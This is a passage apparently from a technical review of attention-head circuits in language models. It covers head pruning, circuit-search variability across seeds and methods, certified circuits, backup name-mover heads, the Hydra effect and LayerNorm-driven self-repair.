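A more cautious approach is to remove only heads that barely contribute. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for such heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored heads in 12 ways, set a head's output to zero if its score passed a threshold, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On average, they could remove 12.18% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

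Earlier work used attention weights to find inactive heads. Many heads place most of their attention on the first token, whose value vector is often close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. This pattern alone identified 4.61% of heads as inactive on average. For most models, the best single criterion was whether a head's output was small compared with the outputs of other heads in the same layer, since a head can attend to several tokens and still produce very little.

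The share of heads removed ranged from about 6% in an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model to about 21% in a version of OLMo-2. In the Llama 3.1 8B base model it was 17% (about 175 of 1,024 heads). Two other benchmarks allowed more removal: 14.45% on WinoGrande (which tests what pronouns refer to) and 21.38% on PIQA (which tests everyday physical knowledge). Each model's published figure is the best result from several scoring methods and thresholds on the same benchmark, so it may slightly overstate how many heads can be removed.

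These percentages are far below the 63% to 65% of heads that causal head gating marks as irrelevant for syntax and commonsense. One reason is that a head counts as inactive only if its output is small, while a head with a large output can still be irrelevant if that output doesn't affect the task. Gating also searches for a set of heads that can be turned off together, and it can turn off one of two redundant heads even if both are active.

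Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (ICLR 2026) selected the inactive 12% of heads separately for each input, so a head that was inactive on a history question could be active on a law question. They also tested only single predictions. When a model writes a longer text, wrongly removing one head can change an early token and spoil the rest.

### Node pruning

The smallest counts come from methods that fit a circuit to a narrow task. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, learn in a single fit on-off masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, individual heads, and the neurons inside them. Their three tasks are indirect object identification, gendered pronouns and greater-than. In the gendered-pronoun task, the model should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" rather than "she". In the greater-than task, it should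 continue "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43.

The following table adds up the heads that the circuits kept in each layer. Haider and colleagues did not run the greater-than task on the Llama models.

| Model | All heads | Indirect object | Gendered pronoun | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 34 (24%) | 32 (22%) | 9 (6%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 260 (22%) | 64 (5%) | 100 (8%) |
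| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 58 (11%) | 32 (6%) | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 92 (9%) | 56 (5%) | |

The circuits in the two GPT-2 models ranked the right answer above the wrong one on at least 95% of test prompts. In GPT-2 small, accuracy was 95.8% on indirect objects, 98.4% on pronouns and 99.2% on greater-than.

The count of 9 heads for greater-than depends on what replaced the outputs of the other heads. Causal head gating uses zeros, whereas Haider and colleagues use resampling ablation, which substitutes outputs from a slightly altered prompt, such as one in which the war starts in 1901 instead of 1950. The 9 heads therefore only have to carry the starting year. Haider and colleagues chose this replacement because zeros put the model in an unnatural state, and the fit might then find a new way to do the task instead of the one the model normally uses. As a result, their counts and the gating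 counts would measure different things even if the tasks were the same.

A circuit's size also depends on how closely it has to match the model. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, node pruning kept 34 heads, while edge pruning, an earlier method that removes connections instead of components, kept 82. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 95.8% for node pruning and 95.2% for edge pruning. However, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.466 for node pruning and 0.169 for edge pruning. The 34 heads are enough to choose the right name, but they reproduce the model's behaviour less closely than the 82 do. This may be partly because the node-pruning loss rewards a wide margin between the right and wrong names as well as similarity to the full model.

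Results from the two Llama models suggest that larger models need a smaller share of their heads for the same task, even though the number of heads rises from 58 to 92 for indirect objects. Haider and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scale adds redundancy, but Gating found a constant share. Haider and colleagues' comparison across model sizes is loose because they chose the strength of the penalty on circuit size separately for each task and model. The 100 heads for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL are all 25 heads in each of four layers. The fit therefore selected whole layers without separating the heads within them, and a smaller set might have been enough.

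The heads that remained in Llama 3.2 1B were mostly in the later layers, and some behaved like those Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small. Several attended to the indirect object and raised its logit, while others attended to the repeated name and lowered its logit. This similarity makes it more plausible that the fit found part of the model's usual mechanism. The labels are somewhat uncertain, because the paper describes two heads in the last layer as attending to the repeated name in one place and to the indirect object in another.

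### Testing published circuits against random ones

A high score for a small circuit means little if a random circuit of similar size would do about as well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) developed statistical tests to address this concern and applied them to six circuits. Two were synthetic, in models built so that the correct circuit was known. The other four, which researchers had discovered in trained models, were for indirect objects, greater-than comparisons, completing a program's documentation ("docstring"), and induction, in which the model continues a sequence it has seen before.

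The strictest tests check whether a circuit has three ideal properties. It should perform as well as the full model. Every connection in it should make a difference (minimality). Once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model should carry no information about how the full model does on the task (independence). The synthetic circuits largely met these standards, so the tests can be passed. Of the discovered circuits, induction passed minimality and independence, docstring passed only minimality, and the circuits for indirect objects and greater-than passed none of the three.

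A separate test of sufficiency compares the candidate circuit's faithfulness with that of randomly drawn circuits. If the candidate is what carries out the task, random circuits that contain all of it should be as faithful, and the rest should be less faithful. The proportion of random circuits that match the candidate's faithfulness should therefore equal the proportion that contain it. If more circuits match it than contain it, other combinations of components can also do the task.

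These results are from 2024 and concern connections as well as heads, so they do not show that the newer head counts are wrong. They do show that such claims are hard to establish, because even the indirect-object circuit, one of the most thoroughly studied in any language model, contains connections it could lose and omits components that carry information about the task. The head counts from gating, K-MSHC and node pruning would be more convincing with the same comparison to random sets. Good performance from a set of 172 heads is stronger evidence if most random sets of 172 heads perform badly.

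### What a sufficient set leaves out

Even a set of heads that passes such tests is sufficient only together with the MLPs. For indirect objects, node pruning kept 12 of the 16 MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 1B and 23 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, although it removed many of the neurons inside them. In the 1B model, 58 of 512 heads were therefore enough only in combination with three quarters of the MLP blocks. Haider and colleagues conclude that the task depends mainly on MLPs. If so, a low head count may reflect how much of the computation happens in the MLPs more than how little computation the task needs.

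The size of a set that is sufficient for one task is also weak evidence of how many heads the model could lose across all tasks. If ten tasks each needed an independent random quarter of the heads, together they would need about 94% of them. Real tasks overlap more than that, particularly in the heads that handle basic grammar, but the example shows that each task can need few heads even when almost every head matters for some task. The much lower share of removable heads on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, is consistent with this, though the methods differ too much for the comparison to be evidence on its own.

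Whether a circuit is sufficient also depends on the prompts in the dataset. The indirect-object dataset that Haider and colleagues used has 30 sentence templates and the greater-than dataset has five, and the test prompts come from the same templates as the training prompts. A circuit could therefore pass by relying on a regularity that does not hold elsewhere. On the greater-than task, Haider and colleagues score only years more than ten away from the starting year, partly to discourage such shortcuts, but a circuit that always predicted 99 would still count as correct for every starting year up to 88. In GPT-2 small, the 9-head circuit was probably not doing this, because its output probabilities stayed close to the full model's, with a divergence of 0.048. However, that comparison used the same five templates, and a sentence that mentions two wars or gives the end date first might need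 heads that the circuit leaves out.

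## Why repeated searches return different sets of heads

Running the search again is the simplest check on a small sufficient set of heads. Nam and colleagues fitted their gates ten times for each combination of model and task, using a different random seed each time. If a task depended on one particular set of heads, and the search reliably found it, the ten fits would agree.

They mostly do not. The table gives the range across the four Llama 3 models. A head counts as facilitating or interfering if its score reached 0.5.

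| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 51–59% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 22–56% |
| Maths | 18–38% | 74–81% | 14–47% |

In Llama 3.2 1B, six of the 512 heads facilitated syntax in all ten fits, and about 369 did so in at least one. The fits were more consistent for maths. No more than 1.3% of heads interfered in all ten fits on any task.

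### How far the ten fits agree

The selected heads vary between fits, but less than chance would predict. In the published results for syntax, a single fit marks 25.6% of heads as facilitating on average. If each fit picked heads independently and at random at that rate, a given head would be picked in all ten fits with probability 0.256¹⁰, or about 0.0001%. It would be picked at least once with probability 1 − 0.744¹⁰, or about 95%. In the actual fits, the share of heads picked every time is thousands of times higher than this baseline, and more than a quarter of heads are never picked, compared with the expected 5%.

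These shares do not determine how similar any two fits are. On syntax in the 1B model, 1.2% of heads facilitated in all ten fits and 27.9% in none. Since an average of 25.6% of heads facilitated per fit, the remaining heads must have facilitated in about a third of the fits on average. If they all facilitated about equally often, two fits would share roughly 18% of the heads that either one used, barely more than the 15% expected from random choice. If some facilitated in nine fits and the others in only one, the overlap would be about 57%. Nam and colleagues describe the sub-circuits as having low overlap, but the shares they report are also compatible with a sizeable group of heads that recurs in nearly every fit.

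Many heads also help in some fits and harm in others. On syntax in the 1B model, 72.1% of heads facilitated in at least one fit and 57.2% interfered in at least one. These shares total 129.3%, so at least 29% of heads did both. A few may have done both within a single fit, which Nam and colleagues found to be rare. Simple redundancy would not produce this change, because the spare head in an OR pair is irrelevant rather than harmful.

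Chance could produce much of it, though. If each fit marked a random 8% of heads as interfering, 57% of heads would receive the label at least once in ten fits. On syntax, the actual share per fit is at most about 11%, because the other heads are facilitating or irrelevant. If a head interferes in one fit, we therefore can't infer much about whether it will interfere in the next.

The ablation check suggests that the labels may still be correct within each fit. A head can be harmful in one combination of heads and useful in another, and the seed may determine which combination the search reaches. Nam and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that heads take part in many overlapping sub-circuits.

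### Different searches and different models

A random seed can also change the model itself. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, with a different seed each time, on short stories mixed with a task that required recalling a secret code given earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, and each used different heads. In one model, which had 128 heads, Xu found four in the first layer that attended back to the code. Zeroing these four cut accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while zeroing four random heads from the same layer left it unchanged.

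This result is less surprising than disagreement between searches of one model. The heads in a layer have no natural order, and swapping two of them along with all their weights leaves the computation unchanged. Two models could therefore learn the same mechanism in differently numbered heads, so it makes more sense to compare the kinds of head they contain. Xu did this for induction and found that every model tested had a group of three to six heads that was necessary for it.

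In the ten gating fits, by contrast, a head's number always refers to the same weights. Relabelling cannot explain why the fits disagree.

### What could make searches of one model disagree

The model may be redundant, with several sets of heads that are each enough for the task, and the random seed would then determine which set the search finds. The search may also be noisy, so that every fit contains the same core heads but gates with little effect end up open or closed by chance. The sets could also differ because researchers chose different types of ablation, performance measures or samples of prompts.

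The ten gating fits used the same ablation, loss and dataset, so researchers' choices are a poor explanation for the differences between them. Those choices matter more when different studies report different circuits. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation procedure, so a search that optimises such a score may select different components when the procedure changes.

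The circuit a search finds also depends on the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) cites a study that treats finding a circuit as statistical estimation. The study used EAP-IG, a method that ranks the connections between components by their estimated effect on the output. The circuits changed markedly when the prompts were paraphrased, even though the behaviour under study was the same.

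Redundancy in the model and noise in the search are harder to tell apart, but they predict different results. If the model is redundant, two sets with few heads in common should each be able to do the task, even when the other set is removed. If the search is noisy, the heads that differ between runs should contribute little, and the heads that recur should account for nearly all of the performance on the task.

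### Every circuit in a toy network

One way to rule out search noise is to test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this in networks small enough to allow it. They first trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested each possible circuit by deleting all the other neurons and connections, and found that 85 circuits still computed XOR without error.

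Méloux and colleagues then looked for the algorithm that each circuit carries out. They assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron wherever its activations fitted that gate. Each circuit allowed 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. This test therefore could not determine which algorithm a circuit used, even when the circuit itself was known.

They repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and this is an undercount, because they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but adding gates beyond four made no significant difference.

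The two trends have opposite implications for language models. A language model is much larger than these networks, which should allow more circuits, but it also uses the same weights for many tasks, which may allow fewer. Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, but found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

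The 85 circuits may include variants of the same mechanism, because any circuit that computes XOR perfectly counts, and adding one harmless connection to a valid circuit gives another valid circuit. The experiment shows that reproducing the network's behaviour is too weak a test to single out one circuit, but it does not show how many of the 85 are independent of one another.

### Two circuits with few shared connections

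In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched directly for independent circuits that perform indirect object identification in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500 in the model. They shared 96, or 4.1% of the connections in at least one of the circuits. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt.

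Although this resembles the OR pattern at the scale of whole circuits, another of Chen and colleagues' measurements counts against that interpretation. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. If the two circuits were redundant, the second should have kept accuracy high. Either it needs some of the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when most of the model is switched off. The search makes this outcome more likely, because one of its objectives favours circuits whose removal destroys performance.

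Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits coexist when the model runs normally and differ from backup components, which take over only after damage. The drop to 46% makes that hard to accept for these two circuits. Each is sufficient in isolation, but the intact model does not seem able to use the second in place of the first.

As repeated searches brought the number of circuits to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. The search also found a circuit with only three connections, and it still found other good circuits when any one of the three was excluded. Three connections are too few for the mechanism Wang and colleagues described, in which several groups of heads pass information along in sequence. The search has probably found routes that work when everything else is set to zero, which need not be the routes the intact model uses. Haider and colleagues avoided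 zero ablation for this reason.

The 4.1% overlap also refers to connections rather than heads. Two circuits can use exactly the same heads but share no connections, so this figure does not mean that the circuits use different heads.

### Many circuits around a shared core

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found that searches return different circuits, but concluded that the circuits carry out the same computation. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. They studied a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The prompt consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the sixth.

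Four of the conditions each used words from a different frequency band of the model's training data, and a fifth, the control, mixed the bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the search on three fresh samples of words in each condition, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. Their search method, ACDC, uses resampling ablation to test each connection in turn and removes it if the output changes by less than a set threshold.

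The table shows how similar the circuits were when only the sample of words changed. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. The last column is a circuit's accuracy on a new sample from the same frequency band, divided by its accuracy on its own sample.

| Pythia model | Overlap between two searches | Accuracy ratio, new sample to own |
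|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 0.990 |
| 160M | 58.9% | 0.998 |
| 410M | 44.6% | 0.999 |
| 1B | 47.8% | 1.004 |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 1.017 |

In the largest model, two searches agreed on little more than a third of the connections, but the circuits still transferred to new words without loss. Transfer alone does not show that the circuits use the same mechanism, because two different copying mechanisms could both work on any words.

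Sorting the connections by how many of the five conditions selected them gives better evidence. Connections selected in only one condition achieved 0% accuracy by themselves, and only 1–2% of them recurred in all three searches. Adding them to the shared connections helped almost as much on other frequency bands as on the band where the search found them. Connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70M.

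That core contains the heads expected from a known copying mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous token and induction heads then find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what came next. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head had connections that all five conditions selected.

The method can also detect a real difference. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the search found circuits that differed in both structure and function. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying.

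These findings weaken the case for several separate circuits. Suppose two circuits share a core of 100 connections, and each has 200 others that the other lacks. They share only 20% of their combined connections, although both may depend on the same core. Gating fits could have low overlap for the same reason, if each includes a common group of heads and a different set of extras.

Requiring a component to appear in every run also makes the core look too small. If each fit has a 90% chance of keeping a head, that head has only a 35% chance of appearing in all ten fits. In the Pythia experiments, connections selected in all five conditions retained 71% of circuit performance in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest, far less than those selected in at least three. The six heads that facilitated syntax in every gating fit may belong to a much larger group of heads that do so in most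 fits.

Noise explains only part of the variation between searches. In the largest model, the strict core alone fails at the copying task, so the task needs additional connections, and different searches can find different ones that work. This is a form of redundancy, although a more limited one than having several complete circuits side by side. An experimenter could test for it in the gating results by keeping only the heads that facilitate in most fits, fully closing all the other gates and measuring performance. If the model still did the task, the fits would probably be variations on one set of heads.

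The conclusion that there is one mechanism has limits. The task is simple, and researchers already knew how transformers solve it. The circuits also depend on resampling ablation, which leaves most of the prompt's information in the rest of the model because the corrupted prompt differs from the original at only five positions. When Bayat Makou and colleagues set the rest of the model to zero instead, circuits in the larger models fell to near-chance accuracy. Chen and colleagues required their circuits to work with everything else set to zero and deliberately made them differ from one another. The two papers looked for different kinds of circuit, so they do not directly contradict each other.

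Changing the search method also changed the circuits. On the same data, the circuits from EAP-IG overlapped with those from ACDC by 28% to 60%. This difference partly reflects the lower quality of the EAP-IG circuits. In the four larger models, they recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Because the EAP-IG circuits barely worked in those models, their differences from the ACDC circuits are weak evidence of redundancy.

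### Keeping a head or keeping its connections

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways to test a circuit. If a search selects only one of head A's connections, the one to head B, edge-level evaluation preserves just that connection. Source-level evaluation also preserves A's connections to all other later components, even though the search rejected them.

Across models, the connections selected in all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The difference was largest in the 1.4B model, at 0.85. A circuit missing most of what the task needs could therefore appear almost complete at source level.

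Causal head gating works at source level, because a gate scales everything that a head writes to the residual stream. If a set of heads passes a sufficiency test, the result may be partly due to connections that no one has identified. Working at source level also limits how far the Pythia results apply to the gating fits. Two ACDC circuits can differ because they keep different connections between the same heads, but two gating fits can differ only in how far they open each head. Disagreement between gating fits is therefore harder to dismiss as a difference in detail, and only a test on the heads would show whether the fits also have a shared core.

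### All the subsets of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests every subset of neurons within groups of twelve in pretrained language models. This was feasible because each group has only 4,096 subsets. The study examines MLP neurons, not heads.

The first experiment used two-choice questions about capital cities on the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Yavuz selected the twelve neurons with the strongest effects under zero ablation. Zeroing them lowered the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. For eight of the ten questions, non-overlapping subsets each produced at least half of the full effect.

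When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital. By the usual standards, the zeroing result alone would have identified them as a group of neurons for recalling capitals, with some redundancy inside it.

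Causal head gating has the same weakness, but this artefact would not make its fits disagree. In Yavuz's experiment, the same neuron was the strongest for all ten questions, which suggests that a constant signal can make results look more consistent. Some of the heads that facilitate the task in all ten gating fits might therefore supply a constant signal that has little to do with the task's content.

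The second experiment avoided this problem with two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of twelve selected neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. Across three models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did. A few neurons were often enough, and the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer ranged from one to eight neurons.

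In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data.

These pairs do not have to be redundant. Suppose twelve neurons have fixed, additive effects that together shift the margin by three times the amount needed to change the answer. One could then split them into two groups that are each sufficient, just as both heads count as sufficient under ADDER when the threshold is low. The link with confidence fits this explanation, since a smaller margin takes less to overcome. Sufficiency here also means only that each subset is enough to change an answer while the rest of the model keeps running.

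### Certified circuits

If small changes to the prompts can alter a circuit, one remedy is to keep only the parts that survive such changes. Anani and colleagues developed a procedure for this that works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, and repeat this to produce many smaller datasets.
2. Run the search on each of them, and record which components or connections it selects.
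3. Keep those that the search selects in more than a set share of the runs, and exclude those that it omits equally often.
4. Abstain on the rest, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The advantage over an ordinary vote is a mathematical guarantee. For every component that the procedure definitely includes or excludes, the decision would stay the same after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

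r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

p is the probability of deleting an example, τ is the share of runs that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the value before rounding is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Anani and colleagues used 1,000 smaller datasets and report the guarantee with 99.9% confidence. Covering more changes requires deleting more of the data. At the same τ, covering 59 changes would take a deletion probability of 99%, so the original dataset would have to be large.

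They tested the procedure on GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG as the search method. In every case, the most accurate circuit reached 100% accuracy, and the table gives the share of the model's connections that this circuit contains.

| Task | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| Harder indirect objects | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.0% | 1.0% |

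The certified circuit also reached 91% accuracy on harder indirect-object prompts from a different distribution, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. The ordinary search had evidently included many unnecessary connections, which fits the view that part of the variation between circuits is noise.

However, certification does not show that a circuit is the only one. In an OR pair, a search might choose head A on every version of the dataset because A's effect looks slightly larger. The procedure would then certify A and exclude B, although B could do the same job. If the search chose each head about half the time, the procedure would abstain on both and leave out a function that the task needs. The Pythia results suggest that this can happen in practice, because the connections selected in every condition were not enough in the largest model. A strict vote on the gating fits might likewise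 discard heads that the model can lose one at a time but not all at once.

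## Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case of redundancy between individual heads comes from the indirect-object task. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the answer to the output of GPT-2 small, other components made up for the loss, and the model still scored the right name above the wrong one by almost as much as before.

### The indirect-object circuit

A model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small does this. The method replaces one head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but lets the change reach only a chosen later component. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and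 so on. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Acts at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attends to "went", the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from the first |
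| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Attends to names and lowers their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Mostly copies names once the name movers are off |

Three of these heads, one duplicate-token and two induction heads, have blurred attention patterns and fit their groups only loosely.

Two groups of heads detect the repeated name. From the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads attend to the word after it, using what the previous-token heads wrote there. Both groups write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and into the name movers' queries.

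The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. With both signals intact, the logit for "Mary" was 3.55 higher than the logit for "John". Inverting the name signal cut this difference to 1.77, and inverting the position signal made the logit for "John" higher by 0.99.

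If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

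### Knocking out the name movers

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. To check that they had not missed any others, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and did not belong to another group, and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

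The negative name movers lowered the answer's logit less than before, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. The small overall drop therefore reflects weaker suppression of the answer as well as new support for it.

Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before name mover 10.0, so they write the same output whether the name movers are on or off. If their measured effect grew, later MLPs or the final normalisation must have processed that output differently.

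A circuit can score well on faithfulness, the usual test, without its backup heads. The full circuit fell short of the model's logit difference by 0.46, while a smaller one without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which the circuit and the whole model should still perform alike after the same heads are knocked out of both. The smaller circuit fails because it stops working without its name movers, while the model keeps working. The full circuit also failed when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets of heads. In the worst case, it differed from the model by 3.09 logits, so it still lacks some components that can do the task.

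Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, searched for backup heads systematically. They ablated each of the other heads twice, once with the name movers on and once with them off, and ranked the heads by how much larger the effect was with the name movers off. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup 94% of the time. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model gave 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The backups disappeared from the top of the ranking when, instead of the name movers, they removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage.

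Much of this agreement is to be expected, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the backup heads by looking at which heads mattered after the same knockout. In a second, more informative experiment, Gong and colleagues turned off the name movers and froze the selected heads at their outputs from the intact model. Performance fell sharply, so the repair depends on those heads changing their output.

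### The Hydra effect

Compensation also occurs in a larger model on a different task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual-recall prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction, with every other component held at its normal value. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of information they might use.

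McGrath and colleagues then looked for the cause by ablating one attention layer at a time and measuring how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of attention layer 20 and barely changed the contributions of the other attention layers. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

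In the intact model, the late MLPs often lower the logit of the top prediction, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They also responded to the ablation of an attention layer that supported the prediction, by lowering the logit less.

If a component is removed, a later one may have less to erase. This can look like repair even though nothing has replaced the lost component. Suppose an early component adds 1 logit to the answer, and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever the first one wrote, for a combined effect of 0.3. Removing the first component then lowers the logit by only 0.3, although its direct effect was 1. The difference of 0.7 counts as compensation, but the later component computes the same function before and after the removal.

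In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, compensation was smaller than the loss for every layer after the thirteenth. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit of compensation to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that depth came from the MLPs, so the most predictable compensation was weaker erasure rather than other attention heads taking over. Because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, their results do not show which heads were involved.

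### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads and used ordinary text in place of a narrow task. They define the amount of repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

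Rushing and Nanda tested every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Removing a head this way often hurt the model's predictions less than the head's direct effect would suggest. They found the same pattern in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B, mostly in later layers.

The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect was hardly related to how much removing the head worsened the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

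Their measure covers only what a head writes directly towards the output, so it reveals little about heads that work through other heads, such as the duplicate-token heads. Rushing and Nanda mention informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

Part of the repair involves no other component at all. Before computing the logits, the model applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If no attention layer or MLP comes after the head,

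Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of the expected −0.5, so normalisation alone repairs 0.19.

The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S decreased on 91% of these tokens under resampling ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. This is another reason to be cautious about methods that set heads to zero, including causal head gating.

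Across models and layers, LayerNorm repaired roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. To get a usable average, Rushing and Nanda set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100%, and they describe the result as a rough indication. The figure is a share of the direct effect, although they sometimes present it as a share of the self-repair.

Another part of the repair comes from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. Most of them normally lower the correct token's logit and lower it less once the head is gone, which is the erasure mechanism at the level of single neurons. In over 40% of the cases tested in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved change from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on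 more than 16% of tokens.

### How repair changes with model size

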